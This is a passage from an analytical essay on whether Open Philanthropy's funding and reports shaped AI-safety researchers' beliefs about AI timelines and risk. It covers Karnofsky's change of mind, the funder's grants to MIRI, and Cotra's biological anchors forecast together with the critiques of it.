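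Someone who puts the early case at 2% has no such protection. For him the early case has a weight of 0.1 and the late case 0.98, so he would propose different work and might well have trouble getting it funded. The replies therefore support premise 5 for people who were more alarmed than the funder, the group Yudkowsky had asked about, but give it little support for people who were less alarmed.

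The commenter's claim about where most of the money went is an impression, but anyone could test it by going through the grants made before November 2022 and judging which timelines each one suited. The same comment cites a public document from 2016, in which Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would probably remain a focus area even without his belief in a more than 10% chance by 2036, but that the belief was important for giving the cause such high priority. He wrote this nine years before the dispute, so he wasn't answering Yudkowsky, and it is better evidence of what guided spending than anyone's memory.

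Karnofsky also replied, mostly about his own probabilities. On grants, he recalled spending significant time between 2016 and 2022 on what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years. He is defending his own decisions, though planning documents from those years could confirm this. He added that people with the shortest timelines often wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, or wanted him to give money away as fast as possible, and that following their advice would often have turned out worse. So these people could disagree with him openly, but he didn't always spend the money as they wished.

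### Tolerating dissent and handing over the money

Yudkowsky had anticipated some of these answers. In his post, he discounted invitations to give dissenting talks, dissenting forum posts by mid-level staff, and public concessions that AI might come by 2036, and said that only evidence that dissenters had held "pragmatic power to control the disposition of funding" would surprise him. He likened the concessions to what a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship might tell passengers heading for the lifeboats, that he sees a 10% chance of it going down within the week. The commenter who had cited the 2016 document objected that Open Philanthropy was among the main groups acting on the possibility that the ship would sink soon.

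The distinction between tolerance and control is fair and matters for premise 5. If only people with long timelines can approve grants, an applicant with short timelines always has to convince someone who disagrees, however friendly the discussion. But Yudkowsky's test is about power inside the funder, and a grantee can lack that power and still dissent without being punished. A record of a grant that an employee approved because of short timelines, over the objections of a superior with long ones, would be stronger evidence than either side's recollections.

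He had a theory about grantees but little evidence for it. When someone replied asking why earnest researchers would produce bad work, he attributed this to both selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered", and said he couldn't estimate the share of each. His example was superforecasters, generalist forecasters chosen for a strong record on short-range questions. He wrote that a funder could hire a group of them and get back a 1% probability that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

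This is one of the few claims in the thread that people could check, and the evidence went against it. One commenter looked up the forecasting tournament that Yudkowsky seemed to mean and found that the superforecasters had given the event at least 5%. Their forecasts of training costs were also much lower than would be expected if they had been leaning towards the funder's opinion. In 2020 Cotra's report predicted that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

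Yudkowsky replied that the superforecasters might have sensed that the funder secretly wanted disagreement in the direction of longer timelines and lower risk, and he pointed to the winners of an essay contest it had run. The commenter answered that one could just as easily argue that a funder would want its forecasters to be more extreme, so that it looked moderate beside them. By this stage the charge of pressure was equally compatible with agreement and disagreement, so no forecast could count against it. Yudkowsky conceded that he should move somewhat towards thinking that the superforecasters had honestly been wrong.

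In the same discussion, the commenter gave forecasts commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, as a second example of forecasters underestimating AI. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for them, because a search of its grants had turned up nothing. Steinhardt replied that it had paid, and guessed that the money went straight to Hypermind, the forecasting company, and so didn't appear as a grant to him. Anyone who sorts researchers into funded and unfunded by searching the grants database will make mistakes of this kind.

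A different limit on dissent may have come from the donor. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, claims that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he says, a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts call the episode one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of a guest. If Habryka is right, premise 5 became weaker in those years, but the risk came from embarrassing the donor, so a grantee who shared all of the funder's estimates could still have missed out on funding.

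### Opinions kept private

Premise 2 looks the safest of the six, since the reports are public and run to hundreds of pages. But one participant in the LessWrong thread recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who were close collaborators of Open Philanthropy or whom it treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

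The participant named nobody because the event was confidential, so the account is very hard to check. The motive is at least plausible. If the story is true, people near the funder had reasons to expect short timelines, most grantees never saw those reasons, and even a grantee who carefully read everything public was judging only a selection of the arguments.

Some also suspect that the funder held back its more alarming research until such views became respectable. Davidson's report on takeoff speeds implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's and came out two months after ChatGPT. Someone who worked on the report's engineering replied that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, that Davidson spent the next year adding features, collecting feedback and testing its robustness, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. The former CHAI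 researcher added that a large, dysfunctional organisation could hardly have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy and polished a long report in two months.

The engineer's account is first-hand, and the spreadsheet's history could confirm it. The account makes deliberate suppression less likely but doesn't fully rule it out, because the report was nearly ready before ChatGPT's release and still came out after it. Either way, the funder's inner circle had the model for more than a year before ordinary grantees could read it.

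### Who agreed, and who was convinced

Yudkowsky's accusation also covered effective altruists in Oxford, two of whom responded to premise 1. On the forum copy of Yudkowsky's post, the philosopher William MacAskill recalled that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AI in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report.

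In 2017 Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, asked well-known staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for when artificial general intelligence would arrive, without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord was one of the eight and holds the curves himself, but written estimates from the time are still better evidence than memories. Six of the dates were earlier than 2050, the median in Cotra's 2020 report, which can't have persuaded those six people because it came out three years later. The 55-year range is also hard to reconcile with strong pressure towards a single date, although Ord didn't say which of the eight, if any, depended on Open Philanthropy's money.

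Staff opinions also varied, as Open Philanthropy's disclaimer had acknowledged. lukeprog, a staff member, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his high estimate of the danger dated from 2010. This variety matters for premise 1 because it makes it harder to say which view a grantee was supposed to share.

Hardly anyone in the exchange testified to premise 3, the central claim of the persuasion argument. The clearest case is Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. He recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet and changing each parameter to a value he thought more accurate, which gave him a median of about 2030, some twenty years earlier than hers. Yudkowsky suspected that the intuition came first and the parameters were chosen to fit it. Kokotajlo conceded that people often fit models to their intuitions. He thought that playing with the model had changed his own intuitions, but said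 this was hard to untangle. By Kelman's standard he seems to have been persuaded, since he adopted Cotra's method and changed its parameters. His example also shows that a reader could accept the funder's reasoning and still reach a very different conclusion.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public, though he hadn't simply agreed with them. He thought it was "kinda" confounding that their authors worked for a big funder, but that this was minor compared with the benefit of having such detailed discussions at all. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest, but thought they failed at the harder task of forming beliefs about timelines without being influenced by what was popular with their "funders and friends".

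This is a long-standing critic's interpretation, and he reported no case of anyone changing an estimate to please a donor. But if correct, it would damage premise 6 even if the other five were true. Grantees could have read the reports honestly, found them convincing and felt free to object, and their agreement would still pass on whatever bias the authors had. It is hard to test for that bias by looking at how staff estimates changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because ChatGPT was new evidence about AI and also made short timelines more respectable. A staff member who shortened her timeline in 2023 might have been responding to either.

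## Where the funder's own views on AI came from

The oldest part of the field can't have got its views from Open Philanthropy's reports, because it held them before the reports came out. Holden Karnofsky encountered the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous in 2007, through people who supported the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013). He disputed much of the argument for years before he recommended any money for work on the problem.

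### The critique of the Singularity Institute

Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman were among the people who interested Karnofsky in the subject. They pointed him to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had argued that the most promising way to do good is to reduce *existential risks*, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, and they presented AI as an especially important one. Years later, Karnofsky described his reaction in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and might not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute, and he took this to mean that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. In a 2010 blog post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but the Institute was not a strong opportunity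 for donors.

Karnofsky gave his full reasons in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than humans, that it would pursue a fixed goal, and that nobody would be able to stop it. The Institute therefore believed researchers had to work out in advance how to give such an AI a "Friendly" goal. Karnofsky made three main objections.

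1. A "Friendly" AI would probably be catastrophic anyway. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. A small error in the goal, or in the AI's picture of the world, would be enough, and nobody could run an experiment first.
2. The Institute neglected the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. Both work out which action would best serve some aim, but a tool displays the answer and an agent carries it out. Google Maps ranks routes and lets the driver choose. Karnofsky thought advanced AI would work like this by default, so an institute that encouraged people to build agents was adding to the danger.
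3. The scenario needed many specific things to happen together, including a sudden jump to general intelligence. He put the chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant above 90%.

He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and seldom tested itself against outside standards. A thief had taken $118,803 from it in a year when its budget was $541,080. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating, and suggested that donors who cared about existential risk set their money aside for other groups. He considered the cause itself relatively promising and planned to investigate it for GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy.

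This was pressure in the ordinary sense, since Karnofsky, a prospective funder, was telling donors to hold back money partly to affect the Institute's incentives. In return, he asked for better management and better arguments. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and said that strong new arguments might lead him to raise money for the Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, conceded that the complaints were either correct or had not received a clear written answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky published a reply about tools and agents that June, and it was Karnofsky who later changed his view on that question.

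### Why the experts' silence stopped counting

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that most of their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss MIRI's concerns, but were uninterested or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. He had assumed that counterarguments existed, and he began to doubt it.

Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. He thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, it got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with ours was a problem. The published criticisms didn't convince Karnofsky, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about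 tools. An early 2015 conference on AI risk strengthened his impression that the missing counterarguments didn't exist.

So the influence he credits to Bostrom's book came mostly from its reception. He had been deferring to experts he had never met, and he stopped when he learned that they hadn't thought about the question. He also had a technical reason for changing his mind. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made systems much harder to inspect than he had expected. That part of his change looks like persuasion by Kelman's standard, because he revised one specific premise of his earlier argument.

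He also credited MIRI with running itself better, and wrote that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about these risks than Bostrom and the relevant MIRI staff. Shulman, along with Vassar, introduced him to the ideas. Another influence was closer to deference, because as his opinion of effective altruists rose, he became more inclined to believe that arguments associated with them were careful.

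By early 2015 he considered the danger real. Over the rest of that year, he changed his mind about when transformative AI might come. The funder therefore arrived separately at the two views that grantees are said to share.

This is Karnofsky's own account of his thinking, but it matches his posts from 2010 and 2012, and it is unflattering because it shows he was slow to change his mind. MIRI had no money to offer him, so the usual suspicion that money bought agreement doesn't apply. His change of mind mattered a great deal to others because Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give a few key people, including him, major weight in choosing causes and grants.

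### Three friends and an unpublished document

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that estimate moderately robust and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%.

He drew partly on surveys. In the one he thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, leading researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He didn't give this much weight because he thought the respondents had answered without much preparation. He thought comparisons between computers and the brain had very limited relevance.

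Karnofsky put much more weight on conversations with a few technical advisers. The three he talked to most were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both worked at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested. Karnofsky described the three as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He pointed out that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample, and that relying on them carried risks. Amodei had already commented on a draft of the 2012 critique.

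For several months the three had been listing the "core open problems" in AI, the kinds of human reasoning that machines could not yet reproduce. Three other early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. The list came out fairly short, and several of the problems looked as if they might have overlapping solutions. Transformative AI would have looked far off if the list had been very long or if each problem had seemed to need its own breakthrough. The group's combined opinions pointed to a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky wrote that he could have ended up much lower if his advisers had given different odds.

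The list was still unpublished when he wrote. He said that his view rested on many undocumented conversations, and that outsiders could probably share it only by becoming experts or by building their own relationships of trust with such advisers. This seriously weakens the premise that the funder published its reasons. He published the outline of an argument in 2016, but its most important step was a judgement about his friends. A grantee who adopted the 10% figure that year without contacts of her own would have been deferring, even if she had read the argument carefully.

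Karnofsky did seek outside opinions. Staff discussed their high-level conclusions with many other AI researchers, in confidence and often briefly, and saw few signs that anyone found them clearly unreasonable. This is somewhat reassuring, though a researcher can find a view reasonable without holding it. Karnofsky also quoted Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about some forms of AI, but said he couldn't find a systematic argument for the position. If people on Ng's side had a good argument that they made only in conversation, Karnofsky was unlikely to hear it from his advisers, who were friends from effective altruism.

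Cotra's 2020 report on timelines began as an attempt to fix this. She explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* that by 2018 or early 2019 the organisation was deciding how to divide a much larger budget, and wanted a firmer answer than it could get from deference and Karnofsky's old conversations. She planned a fairly simple check of the advisers' arguments, but it grew into a much longer project. The reasoning was therefore published about four years after the conclusion, although the check could still have refuted the arguments it started from.

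Cotra had the same background as many of the people who later read her report. She discovered effective altruism at school, read LessWrong, and co-taught a course on effective altruism at Berkeley, where GiveWell provided $5,000 for the students to give away. She joined the staff in July 2016. The funder drew both its employees and its grantees from this community, which makes it harder to treat them as separate groups and say that one influenced the other.

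### What the funder paid MIRI

The funder's dealings with MIRI are a good test of how it treated people who held a strong view about AI before it did. GiveWell's cause report *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. The funder then made four grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2019.

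| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | General support for one year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support for three years |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends and guidance for programmers moving into AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support for two years |

Before the first grant, Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent papers and results. Its technical advisers for the review were Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI. It also paid eight academics for reviews, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Staff judged the total output to be about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers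 probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

A grant designed to make MIRI grow as fast as possible would have been about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. The funder's staff rejected that option mainly because they had doubts about the research. They also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking about AI risk had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it.

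Open Philanthropy still gave several reasons to give MIRI some money. It wasn't sure of its assessment, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI might draw more researchers into a neglected field, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having explained the value alignment problem early. Open Philanthropy knew of detailed public writing by MIRI on the problem from as early as 2001, and acknowledged that conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI.

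Some of these reasons conflict with the idea that the funder wanted agreement. MIRI put an unusually high probability on catastrophic accidents and was pessimistic about preventing them, and staff counted this in its favour because it added intellectual diversity. The reports that Yudkowsky says staff told MIRI to address appeared in 2020 and 2021, so the funder could have valued MIRI's pessimism in 2016 and been less patient with it later. But the same 2016 page lists MIRI's close fit with the funder's values, especially on effective altruism, as another point in its favour. A funder that welcomes disagreement about probabilities but prefers people who share its ethics will still end up with fairly uniform grantees.

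The funder's forecast also affected its judgement of the research. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Three of the four had also supplied the reasoning behind Karnofsky's estimate of how likely transformative AI was to arrive that soon. If their views on AI were wrong, the funder would have misjudged both the arrival date and MIRI's rival research programme. Nobody else in the process had as much influence on either judgement.

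The funder also kept the first grant small because of the signal a larger one would send. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* says that a large grant in 2016 might have signalled a stronger endorsement than staff thought warranted, particularly because they had made few grants in the area. Staff listed this reason after their doubts about the research and their difficulty in evaluating it, so it was probably secondary.

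So staff expected outsiders to treat the size of a grant as a sign of the funder's opinion. MIRI (2016) did publicise its grant, telling supporters that it was the institute's largest to date and had a strong chance of renewal. When people treat grants this way, the funder's wealth gives its opinions a wider audience, whether or not anyone feels pressure. For example, a student deciding whether to take a research agenda seriously can look up how much funding it received.

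In 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $2 million, more than a year's spending in reserve, and other donors, so it could have done without Open Philanthropy. That soon changed, because the 2017 and 2019 general-support grants, if MIRI spent them evenly, together supplied about $2.6 million a year while they overlapped, more than its whole 2016 budget. Yudkowsky's opinions about AI risk were many years old by then, so the money can't have produced them, though it could have affected which of his younger colleagues had jobs.

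### A grant-maker who deferred to engineers

Years after her report, Cotra wrote in an online comment that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and similar engineers at Redwood and METR. Her reasons were that they understood the conceptual arguments she thought most important about as deeply as she did, and had far more hands-on experience of what the most advanced AI systems could usefully do. She still didn't use such systems regularly in her own work.

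A forecaster on the funder's staff was taking her views from this group, and her employer paid or would later pay at least some of its members. Redwood was a major grantee by 2026. METR's position is less clear, since Berger's praise of it doesn't show that his organisation had paid it.

Cotra would have had little to learn from grantees who only repeated the funder's opinions to keep their grants. She thought she could learn from them, which is evidence that she saw them as having independent knowledge, and hands-on experience is a sensible thing to defer to. Her first reason, that they understood the arguments *she* considers most important, is less reassuring, because people with a different framework would be less likely to meet that standard even if they had built more AI systems than anyone at Redwood. In 2016, Karnofsky had relied on friends from effective altruism for similar reasons,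 since they were technically able and he trusted how they thought. In both cases the funder's staff learned from people outside the organisation who were quite like themselves.

### Earlier ideas and later money

The table sets the main ideas beside the dates when the funder's staff took them up.

| Idea | Earlier source | Taken up by the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk is a very promising way to do good | Bostrom; Karnofsky met the argument through Vassar and Shulman, whom he knew from about 2007 | 2012, when Karnofsky called it a relatively high-potential cause |
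| A powerful AI may not share human values, and this is a serious danger | MIRI, in detail by 2001 | Early 2015 |
| Advanced AI may well be an agent and not a tool | The Singularity Institute, before 2012 | Rejected in 2012, taken more seriously by 2016 |
| There is a 10% chance of very advanced AI within about 20 years | Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2014 | May 2016 |
| A few general methods may be enough for transformative AI | The technical advisers' private discussions, 2015–16 | May 2016 |
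| The brain's computing power can help to date transformative AI | Various authors, before 2016 | 2020, in Cotra's report |

One reading of these dates is that the funder learned from the field, so agreement came before the money. This is clearly right about the field's founders. Bostrom, Shulman and the early MIRI staff believed that AI was dangerous when Karnofsky was still arguing with them, and they would have believed it even if Open Philanthropy had never existed. Muehlhauser is another example. He ran the Singularity Institute in 2012, and by 2016 he was doing the research on past AI forecasts that Karnofsky used, but he dated his high estimate of the danger to 2010. Neither persuasion nor pressure from the funder explains why these people agree with it, because they held their views first and persuaded the funder.

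On the other reading, the funder adopted one strand of opinion and then made it much bigger. This explains more about the field as it is now. The field was tiny when the main institutes had budgets of about $1 million each, and most of the people Coefficient Giving supported in 2025 must have arrived after the funder had made up its mind. The funder also favored some views within the field over others. In 2016 it gave MIRI a third of what rapid growth would have cost, on the advice of people who expected more from deep learning. The same division appears later in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, where the former CHAI researcher who defended the funder cited an essay by Christiano as the best explanation of their disagreement with Yudkowsky. Christiano had been one of the funder's advisers, so a grantee could reject MIRI's outlook on good grounds and still be taking a side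 the funder knew well.

Both readings can be true of different people. The dates rule out the idea that the funder invented these views and paid others to repeat them, since nearly every idea in the table is older than the funder's first AI grants. They also rule out the more flattering idea that the funder's reports persuaded the founders, since the founders had taught the people who wrote those reports. The dates are much weaker evidence about anyone who arrived later. *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky's essays and the first grant to MIRI all appeared between 2014 and 2016. MIRI announced its grant on 6 September 2016, the same day Karnofsky (2016) publicly summarised his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. A student who became interested in AI safety that autumn could have come across the argument, the funder's endorsement of it and the prospect of a salary in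 the same week.

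## The biological anchors report as a shared reference for timelines

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted her report on "biological anchors" to LessWrong and asked for feedback. People who joined the field after that could look up a detailed forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. She included a working model, so readers could enter their own numbers and get a different date. The report is therefore a good test of the persuasion argument, because persuaded readers should be able to say which numbers they changed.

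### Six comparisons with biology

Cotra's model treats computing power as the main obstacle to transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual summary from 2022, gives some reasons for this. Many successful algorithms, for example, were decades old and only became competitive once researchers had enough hardware to run them. Computing power is also easy to measure in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

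Cotra's model estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020, and in what year a developer could afford that many. For the first estimate, Cotra used biology as a guide, since the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. Trends in prices and spending help with the second estimate.

Earlier forecasters had also based AI timelines on the brain. Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for around 2010, as Yudkowsky (2021) recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Ray Kurzweil predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would come in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Such forecasts usually relied on one estimate of the brain's computing power, while Cotra used six comparisons, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

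Two of the anchors count operations in nature. The *lifetime anchor* is the number of operations a brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁷. Cotra raised it to 10²⁸, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The *evolution anchor* adds up the operations of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, which gave her a total of 10⁴¹.

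The other four anchors start from a computer model that processes information about as fast as a brain, and ask how much training it would need:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, when reading). *D* is the number of data points the model is trained on, which grows with its number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. *H* is the "effective horizon length", roughly the number of subjective seconds it takes to find out whether a small change made the model better or worse. *H* is about one second for a model that predicts the next word, but could be months for one that learns to manage long projects.

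Three *neural network anchors* assume that the model has as many parameters as is typical for networks of its speed, and they differ only in the horizon *H*. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long from about 12 days to about 32 years. The *genome anchor* also assumes a long horizon, but it assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

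The FLOP and weights in this table are Cotra's, as Epoch AI reports them. The years come from a simplified calculation, explained below.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2038 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2048 |
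| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2059 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2076 or later |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

### From FLOP to a year

The short-horizon anchor, for example, requires 10³² FLOP. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by 2025. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which would pay for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The anchor requires 250,000 times as much, a gap of about 18 doublings.

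Three trends close the gap. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until about 2040, the price of computing keeps halving every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out these figures. With three years for the algorithms, the total is:

1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 ≈ 1.23 doublings a year

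If algorithms improve at that rate from 2020 on, they will account for 1.7 of the 18 doublings by 2025. The remaining 16.3 would take about 13 more years, until 2038. By then the largest run would cost about $97 billion and use 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the requirement would have fallen from 10³² FLOP to the same amount.

Around 2040, spending reaches a limit that Cotra set at 1% of the largest country's GDP. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year, and the total drops to 0.78 doublings a year. The other years in the table are calculated the same way. Adding up the weights from the top gives 30% by 2041 and 60% by 2048, so the median falls in the 2040s.

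Cotra's full model spreads each anchor over a wide range of values. It gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

A tenfold error in the estimated training compute requirement moves the forecast date by only 2.7 years if the date falls before 2040, and by about 4.3 years if it falls later. Errors in the assumed growth rates add up every year, so they can distort the forecast more than errors in the anchors, even though the anchors look like the most speculative part of the report.

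### A model that readers could change

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to spread the key graphics widely, because the numbers were still changing and the conclusions didn't reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" yet. The "yet" suggests she thought they might one day. The model was written in Python, and readers could see other people's forecasts for some of the inputs beside hers.

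One enthusiastic reviewer compared the report to a climate model and said everyone's timelines should come from variations on it. The reviewer thought it assumed very little; someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck, for example, could enter a much larger requirement and a trend for how quickly developers gather data. The reviewer thought the requirement should be substantially lower than Cotra's, and opened conversations about timelines by asking whether the other person had read the report. More than a hundred later posts and comments, some from 2026, link to Cotra's post.

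Daniel Kokotajlo used Cotra's model and got a median of about 2030, which shows how far a reader could depart from Cotra while keeping her method. With her growth rates, a date of 2030 needs a requirement of about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is some 300,000 times less than the medium-horizon anchor and lower than every anchor except the lifetime one. Kokotajlo could also have reached 2030 by assuming faster growth, or by combining faster growth with a lower requirement.

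Nobody could measure the compute requirement, so a reader could choose whatever value produced the date she already believed in. But she would then have to defend that value, and others could dispute it. Some inputs, such as the growth rates, also became measurable within a few years, unlike a bare intuition about a date.

People can also use the model without believing it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters predicted several quantities close to Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar and the institute put these predictions into her model. The superforecasters expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. Their predictions moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090 and gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly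 for that chance, defining transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in world output in one year, their median answer was 3.75%. So the superforecasters' doubts went well beyond prices and budgets, and they would probably have rejected the anchors too.

Epoch AI later built a similar tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which lets users adjust investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the computing power required. It uses an estimate based on the measured performance of neural networks instead of comparisons with biology. Epoch names Cotra's report as the most similar earlier work.

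Cotra's draft report is over 200 pages long. Epoch AI thought it had probably had a major influence on many AI safety researchers, although few people were likely to have read it in full. If so, most of those it influenced had relied on a summary, a conversation or its estimate of 2050. A shortened argument could have persuaded them, but some of the influence must have been deference.

### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies to it

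Yudkowsky published his critique of the report in December 2021 as a series of imagined conversations, the first with Moravec. He argued, among other things, that evolution and engineers solve problems by such different mechanisms that we can learn little from the brain's operations about what an AI will need. He also argued that researchers will keep looking for new methods, and that a new method could make any calculation based on the old ones irrelevant.

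Yudkowsky also thought the track record was bad. In Astral Codex Ten's paraphrase of the dispute, the report's defenders say the method is stable because it would also have given a date of around 2050 if someone had applied it years earlier. Yudkowsky replies that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts human-level AI 30 years away.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. He thought its purpose was to set limits on when transformative AI would arrive. Training one enormous model is a crude way to build it, so the year when a developer can afford to do that is roughly the latest one should expect it, and a cleverer method could produce it sooner.

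This answers much of Yudkowsky's point about new methods, but it conflicts with Cotra's median of 2050. If 2050 is a soft upper limit, the median should be earlier. Cotra expected the model's errors to partly cancel. She thought it overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and understated it in the long term. Still, a reader who remembered only the number would have mistaken a limit for a best guess.

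The former CHAI researcher who defended Open Philanthropy in the LessWrong thread under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* called biological anchors the worst way to predict timelines apart from all the others. The researcher said the method depends on a claim that the efficiency gap between natural and artificial devices is roughly the same in different domains. Engineers could then estimate how far they are from matching the brain from how far they are from matching, say, a bird's wing or an eye. The researcher found this claim odd and thinly supported, mainly by an eight-page document with a few comparisons, and would have found it more convincing with more comparisons and a check on whether the gap was similar in 1950 and 2000.

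Another commenter in the thread thought such an argument should hardly move even someone who has no better one, because a strange model is one unlikely hypothesis among many and writing it out in detail doesn't make it more likely. The researcher replied that someone who starts with only vague opinions can reasonably change them a lot in response to a weak argument, provided it has some connection to reality. This disagreement affects how to judge a grantee who was new to the subject, read the report in 2020 and moved her median to 2050. She overreacted if the commenter is right, even if she understood every step, but if the researcher is right, she did the best she could with the arguments available.

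Other critics looked at how Cotra combined the anchors. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, his main complaint was its "ecumenical" approach, presumably meaning that Cotra gave some weight to every hypothesis instead of choosing between them. His review did not appear in the public folder of comments until September 2022, so most early readers of the report did not have it.

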